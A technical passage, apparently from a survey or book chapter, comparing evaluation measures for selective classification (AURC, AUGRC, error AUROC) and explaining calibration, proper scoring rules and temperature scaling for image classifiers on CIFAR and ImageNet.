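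*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduces AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It replaces selective risk with the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of images, $N$. In the example, this generalized risk is 0 twice, 0.1 five times, 0.2 twice and 0.3 once. It never falls as coverage grows, because the denominator stays the same. A plain average of the ten values is 0.12. The trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines starting from zero at zero coverage, gives 0.105. The two differ by the error rate divided by $2N$, which is negligible with 10,000 images.

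### The weight of a single error

An error at rank $r$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every $k$ from $r$ to $N$, and nothing before that. Its contribution to AURC is therefore

$$w_{\text{AURC}}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

In the generalized risk, the same error adds $1/N$ at each of these $N-r+1$ points, so its contribution to the plain average is

$$w_{\text{AUGRC}}(r) = \frac{N-r+1}{N^2}$$

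The three errors in the example have ranks 3, 8 and 10. They contribute 0.143, 0.034 and 0.010 to AURC, so the error at rank 3, which has confidence 0.97, accounts for more than three quarters of the total. They contribute 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 to AUGRC.

On the 10,000 images of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set, the two measures differ much more. The table gives both weights multiplied by 10,000:

| Confidence rank of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
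|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.79 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC weights an error on the most confident prediction about 14 times as heavily as an error at the median confidence rank, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily. Half of the top error's weight in AURC comes from points on the curve where the classifier answers 75 images or fewer. Few people would run a classifier that rejects more than 99% of its images, and the risk measured on so few images is mostly noise.

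Because of its steep weights, AURC can also differ between scores with the same AUROC and AUGRC. Suppose another score places the three errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8 instead of 3, 8 and 10. Error AUROC stays at 15/21 and AUGRC at 0.105, but AURC improves from 0.187 to 0.146. If the errors are at ranks 5, 7 and 8, error AUROC worsens to 14/21, but AURC is 0.166, still better than the original 0.187.

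Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, defend the emphasis on confident predictions, arguing that these stay accepted longest as the threshold rises, so attending to them improves selective prediction overall. This is a good reason to give confident errors more weight, as AUGRC also does, but it does not determine how steep the weights should be. If a user will answer only the most confident 5% of images, errors on the rest are irrelevant and both measures average over the wrong range. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, suggest averaging selective risk over only the required coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC.

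### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

AURC from a test set is an estimate of the value for the whole population of images. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* derives that value. Let $G(x)$ be the share of the population with confidence no higher than that of image $x$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G(x))\,\ell(x)\big]$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the image. The weight is the limit of the harmonic sum above. It averages to one over all images, so AURC redistributes the ordinary error rate towards confident errors, and a score unrelated to the errors gives an AURC equal to the error rate. The weight has no upper limit, because $-\ln(1-G)$ grows without bound as $G$ approaches 1.

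The paper studies two estimators. With $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, and $r$ again the rank from the most confident image, the weights are

$$\hat\alpha_r = H_N - H_{r-1}, \qquad \hat\alpha'_r = \ln\frac{N+1}{r}$$

Averaging $\hat\alpha_r e_r$ over the test set gives the usual AURC, which is 0.187 in the example. The logarithmic weights give 0.171, and their estimate is always lower when there are errors. With 10,000 images, a top-ranked error has a weight of 9.79 in the usual AURC and 9.21 in the logarithmic version. Both estimators are biased in general but approach the population value as the test set grows. Both are also quick to compute, since sorting the images takes most of the computation.

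AURC values also depend on the software used to compute them. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoid rule over coverages from $1/N$ to 1 and divides by the width of that range. This gives 0.191 for the ten predictions, or 0.172 without the division. According to the study, an AURC computed on predictions pooled from five networks can also differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, because each network's confidences had been rescaled with a different temperature. Some papers also multiply AURC and AUGRC by 1,000. Comparisons are therefore safest when the same program computes every value.

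### AUGRC as a mixture of accuracy and ranking

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and error AUROC. To derive the formula, let $E$ be the number of errors and $\text{acc}$ the accuracy. Under the trapezoid rule, an error at rank $r$ adds $(N-r+\tfrac12)/N^2$ to AUGRC, where $N-r$ counts all images ranked below it, both correctly and incorrectly classified.

Summed over all errors, the right predictions ranked below an error are the misordered pairs. There are $E(N-E)$ pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, and a share $1-\text{AUROC}$ of them is misordered. The wrong predictions ranked below an error add up to $E(E-1)/2$, since each pair of errors counts once. The halves add $E/2$. The total is

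$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{(1-\text{AUROC})\,E(N-E) + E^2/2}{N^2}$$

and because $E/N = 1-\text{acc}$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

In the example, this is $\tfrac{6}{21}\times 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.105$. Under a perfect order, only the second term, 0.045, would remain. AUGRC is also the probability that, for two images drawn at random, the classifier gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second.

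Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed lowers AUGRC. The formula also determines how much a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. A classifier with 95% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.92 has an AUGRC of 0.0051. One with 96% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.90 has a better AUGRC of 0.0046.

If two scores rank the same predictions, their accuracy is identical, so AUGRC must put them in the same order as AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, therefore reports AUROC and draws no further conclusions from AUGRC. Reporting both for one network measures the same thing twice. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy also varies, or when the loss is something other than right or wrong.

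### A reversal on CIFAR-10

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed.
- Its assessment of the ranking should depend on how far the order is from the perfect one, as AUROC's does.
- It should work with any uncertainty score.
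- It should work with any measure of error.

By their assessment, AUGRC meets all five requirements. AURC fails the second and third, and error AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy. The list partly reflects preference, since the third requirement comes close to prescribing a weight linear in rank and the first excludes every pure measure of ranking. The second is harder to dismiss because few users would want a measure that gets worse when both accuracy and ranking improve.

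They then compared 13 scores on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking on five of the six. Each measure gave a stable ranking across 500 resampled test sets per dataset, so the random choice of test images does not explain the disagreement.

On CIFAR-10, they closely examined the entropy of averaged Monte Carlo dropout predictions and DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra output for abstaining and uses that output as the score. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its predictions better, but dropout entropy had the better AURC. In the full comparison, DeepGamblers was eighth of 13 by AURC and third by AUGRC, while dropout entropy was fifth and seventh.

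The reversal came from a few confident errors among 446. Four of them caused the first four peaks of the DeepGamblers risk curve, at coverages up to about 27%. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A classifier that correctly identifies a mislabelled image will usually do so with high confidence, so its correct prediction counts as the kind of error that raises AURC most.

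The weights determine the size of this effect. For a CIFAR-10 network with an AURC of 0.0086 and an AUGRC of about 0.0076, one additional error at the top rank would raise AURC by about 11% and AUGRC by a little over 1%. Wrong labels affect both measures, but a few can be enough to decide a comparison by AURC.

### Comparing different classifiers

Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing models by error AUROC at all. Each model makes different mistakes, so each model's score is tested on a different task, and a higher AUROC may only mean that the mistakes were easier to spot. They note that out-of-distribution detection usually avoids this problem, because the out-of-distribution images are the same for every model. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection in *ECUAS$_n$* and liken the comparison to testing two systems on different datasets.

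Galil and colleagues use error AUROC for the opposite reason. They compared 523 networks trained on ImageNet and wanted to separate the quality of the confidence ranking from large differences in accuracy. AURC does not allow this. Estienne and colleagues' results for three CIFAR-10 networks show the problem. The table derives the error rates from their normalised values, and AUGRC from the formula above:

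| Network | Error rate | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7.4% | 0.922 | 0.0092 | 0.0081 |
| VGG19 | 6.1% | 0.921 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 |
| RepVGG | 4.7% | 0.922 | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |

The three networks rank their errors about equally well. AURC and AUGRC both order them by accuracy.

Excess AURC does not remove the effect of accuracy either. Galil and colleagues consider two classifiers that each give all their predictions the same confidence, so neither can rank its predictions. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.32, while the one with 80% accuracy has 0.18. A confidence score with no ranking information has an excess AURC of about $-\text{acc}\ln\text{acc}$, which shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 1.

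An invented stock-market example from the same study illustrates the argument for AUROC. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Error AUROC is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, while A scores better on AURC and AUGRC. An investor who can skip stocks would choose B and never lose money, but one who must act on every stock would choose A.

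Ding and colleagues give the opposing example, in an argument that Galil and colleagues describe and answer. If a classifier's least confident right answers become wrong and every confidence stays the same, error AUROC can rise even though the classifier has only become worse. In the ten predictions, changing the right answer with confidence 0.60 into an error lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.60 but raises error AUROC from 0.71 to 0.83. AURC worsens from 0.187 to 0.208, and AUGRC from 0.105 to 0.12.

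Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's confidence would not stay the same if its answer changed. They also argue that the higher AUROC is deserved, since a classifier altered in this way until AUROC reaches 1 has confidences that perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The second reply is weak because the original classifier gives the same right answers at the same high confidences, so a user could apply the same threshold to it and get the same result. At every coverage, the altered classifier makes at least as many errors as the original, so it is no more useful, even though its confidence identifies its own mistakes more reliably.

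Their evidence from real networks is stronger. Across the 523 models, the rank correlation between error AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. AUROC was therefore not systematically higher for less accurate models. However, the same study found strong correlations within families of similar architectures, positive in some and negative in others, which can cancel out in the overall correlation. A correlation near zero also cannot show that two models' errors were equally hard to detect.

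Error AUROC thus describes reasonably well how a score ranks its own classifier's errors, but it is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers. The area measures can also be misleading for that choice. In a comparison by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but it cannot exceed 95% accuracy on ImageNet at any coverage, while the transformer does so at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs 95% accuracy can see this difference by comparing the largest coverage at which each model reaches that accuracy, but not from any of the four summary numbers.

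### Holding the predictions fixed

The dispute disappears when every score ranks the same predictions, because the errors are then the same for every score. Cattelan and Silva applied this idea in *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods for deep-learning based image classification*, using ResNet-50 and WideResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each architecture as a single network, as a deep ensemble of four, and with ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. For each combination, they fixed the predicted classes and changed only the score.

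The candidate scores were confidence (the largest probability after averaging), entropy and, for the ensembles and dropout, three measures of disagreement: mutual information, the variance of the probabilities averaged over all classes, and the variance for the predicted class alone. Confidence matched or beat most of the other scores over a large part of the risk-coverage curve. With deep ensembles, the disagreement measures performed about equally on CIFAR-10, and confidence was the best choice on CIFAR-100. For single networks, confidence was slightly better than entropy.

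These results suggest that much of a deep ensemble's advantage under rejection comes from its better predictions, and that measuring its members' disagreement adds little for this task. The study reports only curves, without intervals, so it cannot establish small differences.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, supplies numbers for one ResNet-18 that made 708 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set. Besides confidence and entropy, the experiment tested the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. It also combined the scores by logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate images:

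| Score | Error AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence | 0.923 | 8.60 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8.57 | 8 | 281 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 18.45 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8.56 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 13.57 | 34 | 286 |

Confidence and entropy rank the images almost identically. Over 2,000 resamples of the test images, the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.00002 to 0.00067, so the data do not show that either ranks better. Adding distance made the ranking clearly worse, mainly among the most trusted images. It raised AURC by 59%, whereas the formula for AUGRC gives an increase of 37%. These results come from a single training run and a deliberately simple distance measure, so they do not rule out that a better measure would help.

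In Traub and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the confidence of an ordinary network ranked twelfth of 13 methods on CIFAR-10 under both AURC and AUGRC. The two findings are compatible because many of the higher-ranked methods also changed the predictions, by using a different training loss or averaging dropout passes. Traub and colleagues therefore evaluate accuracy and ranking together, which is what someone choosing a complete system needs. Testing whether mutual information is a better score than confidence requires fixed predictions instead.

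Changing the temperature can change how predictions rank by confidence, even though the predictions themselves stay the same. Galil and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on separate data usually improved error AUROC on ImageNet. A new score should therefore have to beat confidence computed at a fitted temperature.

### Costs and probabilities

When each prediction counts only as right or wrong, all four measures depend only on where the errors fall in the order. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that such measures cannot detect differences in how serious the errors are. Two systems can have errors at the same ranks, and therefore the same AURC, even if one makes its most serious errors with high confidence and the other makes them with low confidence. AURC can even give a better score to the system that is worse once severity is counted. AURC and AUGRC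 can take severity into account if the 0 or 1 for each prediction is replaced with the severity of its error, provided that someone can put a number on it.

Estienne and colleagues raise a different objection to AURC, which applies equally to AUGRC and error AUROC. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged, so a network that reports 0.99 when it should report 0.80 suffers no penalty. They return to Chow's rule. Since the cost of abstaining is unknown, they average the user's total cost over all its possible values, with a parameter $n$ that sets how much weight small values receive. With 0/1 errors and many classes, the cost of one prediction is

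$$C_0 = u - e\ln u, \qquad C_1 = u^2 + 2(1-u)\,e$$

where $e$ is 1 for an error and $u$ is one minus the confidence. An error made with 97% confidence costs 3.54 under $C_0$ and 1.94 under $C_1$. At 55% confidence, it costs 1.25 and 1.30.

The choice of $n$ can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10 with unadjusted confidences, ResNet20 beats VGG19 at $n=0$, which penalises VGG19's overconfidence heavily, but loses at $n=1$. AURC also ranks VGG19 higher. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. They acknowledge that their measures may not suit a user who sets the threshold by experiment and needs only the order of the scores, without interpreting them as probabilities.

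## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Rejection curves test only the order of a network's confidences, but using Chow's rule to decide whether a letter needs a human reader also relies on their values. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Its definitions differ in how many of a network's probabilities must match those frequencies.

### Three definitions

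Let $f(X)$ be the vector of $K$ probabilities for an image $X$, $f_k(X)$ its entry for class $k$, $\hat y(X)$ the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. The three definitions, which must hold for every class $k$ and every value the outputs take, are:

$$\text{full vector:}\quad P\big(Y=k \mid f(X)=p\big)=p_k$$

$$\text{each class:}\quad P\big(Y=k \mid f_k(X)=q\big)=q$$

$$\text{top prediction:}\quad P\big(Y=\hat y(X) \mid \max_k f_k(X)=q\big)=q$$

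Full calibration groups images that share the entire vector of predicted probabilities, class calibration groups those that share the probability of one class, and top calibration groups those that share a confidence, whichever class the network predicts. Guo and colleagues use top calibration, which is the easiest to check. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) aim for full calibration in *CalArena*, a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities.

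An invented test with 300 images and three classes separates the definitions:

| Output for cat, dog, deer | Images | Cats | Dogs | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The confidence is always 0.8 and the prediction is right 80% of the time, so the top prediction is calibrated. Each class is also calibrated. For example, 200 images have a deer probability of 0.1, and 20 of them show deer. But the full vector is not calibrated, because when the network predicts a cat, it gives dogs and deer a probability of 0.1 each, while 20% of these images show dogs and none show deer.

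If the 20 deer that the network classified as dogs were cats instead, class calibration would fail as well, because none of the 200 images with a deer probability of 0.1 would show a deer. The top prediction would still be right 80% of the time.

Full calibration implies both class calibration and top calibration. Class calibration implies top calibration for confidences above one half, since a class with more than half the probability is always the predicted one. This argument fails below one half, because a class can have a probability of 0.4 without being the predicted one.

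A user who rejects doubtful predictions and considers all errors equally bad needs only the confidence to be calibrated. If some errors are worse than others, the expected loss also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. Confidence can also be calibrated overall but not for individual classes, because underconfident ship predictions can offset overconfident cat predictions.

### Calibration without accuracy or ranking

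A model that ignores the image and always outputs the class frequencies satisfies all three definitions. On CIFAR-10 it gives each class a probability of 0.1, and each class makes up a tenth of the test images. Its accuracy is 10%, and because it assigns every image the same confidence, its error AUROC is 0.5 and its rejection curve is flat. Berta and colleagues say the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to replace its outputs with the class frequencies in a held-out sample.

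Ashukha and colleagues use the same model to warn that tuning the temperature directly to reduce the usual calibration error would give an optimum at infinity, because constant, uniform predictions minimise that error. When the error is measured on the top prediction, this is true only at infinity itself. Any finite temperature leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so a network with 94% accuracy whose confidences were lowered to just above 0.1 would be extremely underconfident.

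A network can also rank its predictions well but be badly calibrated. Suppose a two-class network gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 60% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90%. Moving every confidence halfway towards 1 turns 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.95. The order of the predictions stays the same, so the accuracy-rejection curve, AURC, AUGRC and error AUROC don't change, but predictions with a stated confidence of 0.8 are now right only 60% of the time.

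The distortion matters when a user sets a threshold by weighing errors against abstentions. If the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, the network should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.75. On 1,000 images with the original confidences, it answers 500, gets 50 of those wrong and abstains on the rest, for a total penalty of 50 + 500 × 0.25 = 175. With the distorted confidences, it answers all 1,000 and gets 250 wrong, for a total penalty of 250.

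Other distortions improve calibration. Squaring the confidences of the ten predictions used earlier lowers their average from 0.83 to 0.71, close to the accuracy of 0.70.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a loss on predicted probabilities whose expected value is lowest when they equal the true ones. The two common examples are the Brier score and the log loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood. For one image with true class $y$,

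$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{1}[y=k]-p_k\big)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\log p_y$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a network outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the Brier score is 0.14 and the log loss 0.36. If the third class is correct, they are 1.34 and 2.30. The Brier score never exceeds 2, while the log loss has no upper limit, which is why Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score. Ashukha and colleagues also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so values from different papers can differ by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10.

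To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose the true probabilities are $q_1,\dots,q_K$. The expected score is then

$$\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2 + 1-\sum_k q_k^2$$

Only the first sum depends on the prediction, and it is zero exactly when $p=q$. The absolute error $1-p_y$ lacks this property. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, the expected error is lowest when the prediction gives that class a probability of 1.

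The same algebra splits the average score of a whole model. Let $q(X)$ now be the class frequencies among all images that get the same output as $X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k \big(f_k(X)-q_k(X)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sum_k q_k(X)^2\Big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(X)\,\|\,f(X)\big)}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H\big(q(X)\big)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

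The calibration term is zero only for a model with full calibration. The refinement term measures how mixed the classes remain among images with the same output. In the cat, dog and deer example, the Brier score of 0.34 consists of 0.02 for calibration and 0.32 for refinement. The two-class network, its distorted copy and a constant model compare as follows, with the two classes equally common:

| Model | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
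|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 75% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Distorted confidences | 75% | 0.70 | 0.0425 | 0.33 | 0.3725 |
| Always the class frequencies | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The distortion affects only the calibration term, because images that shared an output before still share one afterwards. Berta and colleagues cite a general rule that correcting a trained network's outputs can never reduce the refinement term, and increases it only if the correction merges outputs that were different. So if a correction lowers the Brier score, it must have improved calibration.

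Refinement differs from ranking errors by confidence. Changing the temperature can alter that ranking but not the refinement term, because different probability vectors remain different after the change.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Networks can be overconfident even though they normally train on the log loss, a proper scoring rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that such a rule guarantees calibration only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data. Neither condition holds in practice, so confidence can keep rising after a network has learned to classify its training images, as described earlier.

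Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 kept getting more accurate late in training while its probabilities got worse. Test error and test log loss both fell sharply when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. Over the rest of training, the error fell further, from 29% to 27%, but the log loss rose.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. Calibration got worse with more layers, with more filters per layer and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training. It improved with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim that these factors cause miscalibration.

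Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T=2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 63% instead of 84%. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy cannot change. To find $T$, one holds back some labelled images (5,000 of the 50,000 training images in their CIFAR experiments), keeps the network fixed and minimises the log loss on them. This takes a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the best temperature achieves:

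$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

The total of the true classes' logits over the held-out images equals the total of the model's expected logits under its predicted probabilities. The average entropy of the predictions therefore equals their average log loss. Because this is only one equation, it does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy at every level of confidence.

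In practice they came close. The table gives some of the results from Guo and colleagues, with the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence:

| Dataset and network | Test error | Calibration error, before | After | Log loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.329 | 0.210 |
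| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 5.9% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.469 | 0.459 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 24.9% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.116 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 1.013 | 0.903 |
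| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.664 | 1.656 |

Stochastic depth skips random layers during training. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. Before correction, the ResNet-110's log loss on CIFAR-100 was only slightly lower than LeNet's, although it made far fewer errors. Correcting the outputs with one fitted number reduced the ResNet-110's loss by nearly a third and hardly changed LeNet's.

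More flexible corrections did not do better. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor, but the fitted factors were nearly identical. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the logits. On CIFAR-100, this meant fitting 10,100 parameters on 5,000 images, and it raised the ResNet-110's calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5%.

### Later architectures

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks become less calibrated as they grow larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 models from 16 families, using ImageNet instead of CIFAR. The best-calibrated models included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. Both were among the most accurate models, and they remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling.

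Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher calibration error, but they also made fewer mistakes. The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet variant on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its calibration error after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect the architecture is responsible, but their comparison of existing families does not isolate its effect.

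A miscalibrated classifier can also have too little confidence. One family of networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was clearly underconfident. It was the only family trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of each training label's probability to the other classes. In a separate experiment, label smoothing reduced calibration error before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the networks trained without smoothing were better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues conclude that label smoothing acts like an untuned temperature.

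They then asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate or the better-calibrated of two models. In one pair, the larger model's classification error was 8 percentage points lower and its calibration error was 0.9 points higher. The larger model had the lower total penalty for errors and abstentions at every abstention rate up to 70%. However, this comparison fixes the share of images on which each model abstains, so only accuracy and ranking can affect the result. The distorted two-class network above would have incurred no extra penalty. A test of calibration would have to let each model's confidence values determine when it abstains.

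### Comparing corrections by their Brier score

CalArena covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, most of them tables of data, and asks which correction works best. Berta and colleagues measure the fall in Brier score, because the calibration error alone would favour methods that destroy information, such as the constant model. Their main image benchmark for more than two classes has 20 combinations, including networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives average improvements there, multiplied by 100, with negative values for a deterioration:

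| Correction | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Quantile binning | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

Quantile binning reduces the calibration error by almost 7 percentage points but lowers accuracy by 11 points, so the choice of measure matters. The method sorts the held-out images by their probability for one class, divides them into ten equal groups and replaces each probability with the class's observed frequency in its group. On CIFAR-100, the top group contains a tenth of the images, but only about a hundredth of all images belong to the class. The class's frequency in that group therefore cannot be much above 0.1, however high the network's original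 probabilities were. The method repeats this for every class and rescales the results to sum to one, which leaves many classes tied or nearly tied.

Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but it penalises large ones by an amount that depends on the number of classes and held-out images. This suggests that overfitting caused matrix scaling to fail, both here and in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The gain in accuracy is related to full calibration. If an output ranks cats just above dogs but most images with that output show dogs, correcting the vector also corrects the prediction. A single temperature cannot do this because it doesn't change which class ranks first.

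The four researchers who built the benchmark had earlier invented the winning method. They have published the predictions and the code, so others can repeat the comparison. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found structured matrix scaling too slow to run. A mixture of the original, temperature-scaled and uniform probabilities came first there, and ordinary temperature scaling was still among the top three.

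### Comparing uncertainty methods at their best temperature

Temperature also affects comparisons between methods for estimating uncertainty. In Guo and colleagues' results, for example, DenseNet-40 has a lower log loss than ResNet-110 with stochastic depth on both CIFAR datasets before the temperature is corrected, but a higher log loss afterwards.

Ashukha and colleagues found such reversals throughout a large study of ensembles. They tested deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and several other methods, using four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of dropout and the Laplace approximation over a single ordinary network nearly vanished once every method had its best temperature, except with the VGG architecture. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first with two of the architectures only after this adjustment.

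The clearest case was test-time augmentation on ImageNet. Each member of an ensemble sees a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. This lowered the log-likelihood of deep ensembles at the default temperature but raised it at the best temperature, so anyone who compared only the values at the default temperature would have rejected a useful method.

Ashukha and colleagues therefore propose the calibrated log-likelihood, the average log-likelihood at the best temperature:

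$$\text{CLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}(T^*)$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}(T^*)$ is the probability of the true class of image $i$ at the temperature $T^*$ that maximises the log-likelihood on separate images. The measure scores the model after this temperature correction, so it does not penalise faults that adjusting the temperature can fix.

CIFAR has no separate images for this purpose, only a training set and a test set. Holding back training images, as Guo and colleagues did, yields networks that are not comparable with those trained on all 50,000. Splitting the test set once avoids this, but the result then depends more on chance. Ashukha and colleagues use test-time cross-validation instead:

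1. Divide the test set at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and compute the log-likelihood on the other.
3. Swap the halves and do the same.
4. Repeat with five random divisions and average the results.

No image contributes to the temperature used to score it. The procedure requires test labels, so it suits comparisons between methods, but anyone deploying a classifier still needs their own labelled images.

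This measure expresses each method's performance as the number of independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match it. Computing it required training 128 networks for every architecture on each CIFAR dataset. Many popular methods that average dozens of predictions per image performed only as well as an ensemble of a few independently trained networks.

Calibrated log-likelihood still depends heavily on accuracy. Across the models in the study, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before calibration and above 0.95 after it. The decomposition explains the increase. A good temperature removes much of the calibration term, which varies between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and leaves mostly refinement. For a fully calibrated model with accuracy $a$ on $K$ classes, the refinement term is the whole log loss, and it must lie between two limits:

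$$2\ln 2\,(1-a) \;\le\; \text{log loss} \;\le\; -a\ln a-(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

The log loss reaches the lower limit if the model gives one class all the probability on most images and splits it evenly between two classes on the rest. It reaches the upper limit if the model has the same confidence on every image and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. With ten classes, the limits are 0.07 and 0.31 at 95% accuracy, and 0.28 and 0.94 at 80%. The corrected ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 has a 6.2% error rate, which gives limits of 0.09 and 0.37, and its log loss of 0.21 falls between them.

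Accuracy thus sets the range of log-likelihoods a calibrated model can have, and how well the model separates easy images from hard ones determines where it falls in that range. When two methods differ in accuracy by several points, their calibrated log-likelihoods will mostly reflect that difference. Minderer and colleagues account for this by fitting a straight line that predicts log loss from classification error across their models, then comparing how far each model lies above or below it.

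## Estimating calibration error from a finite test set

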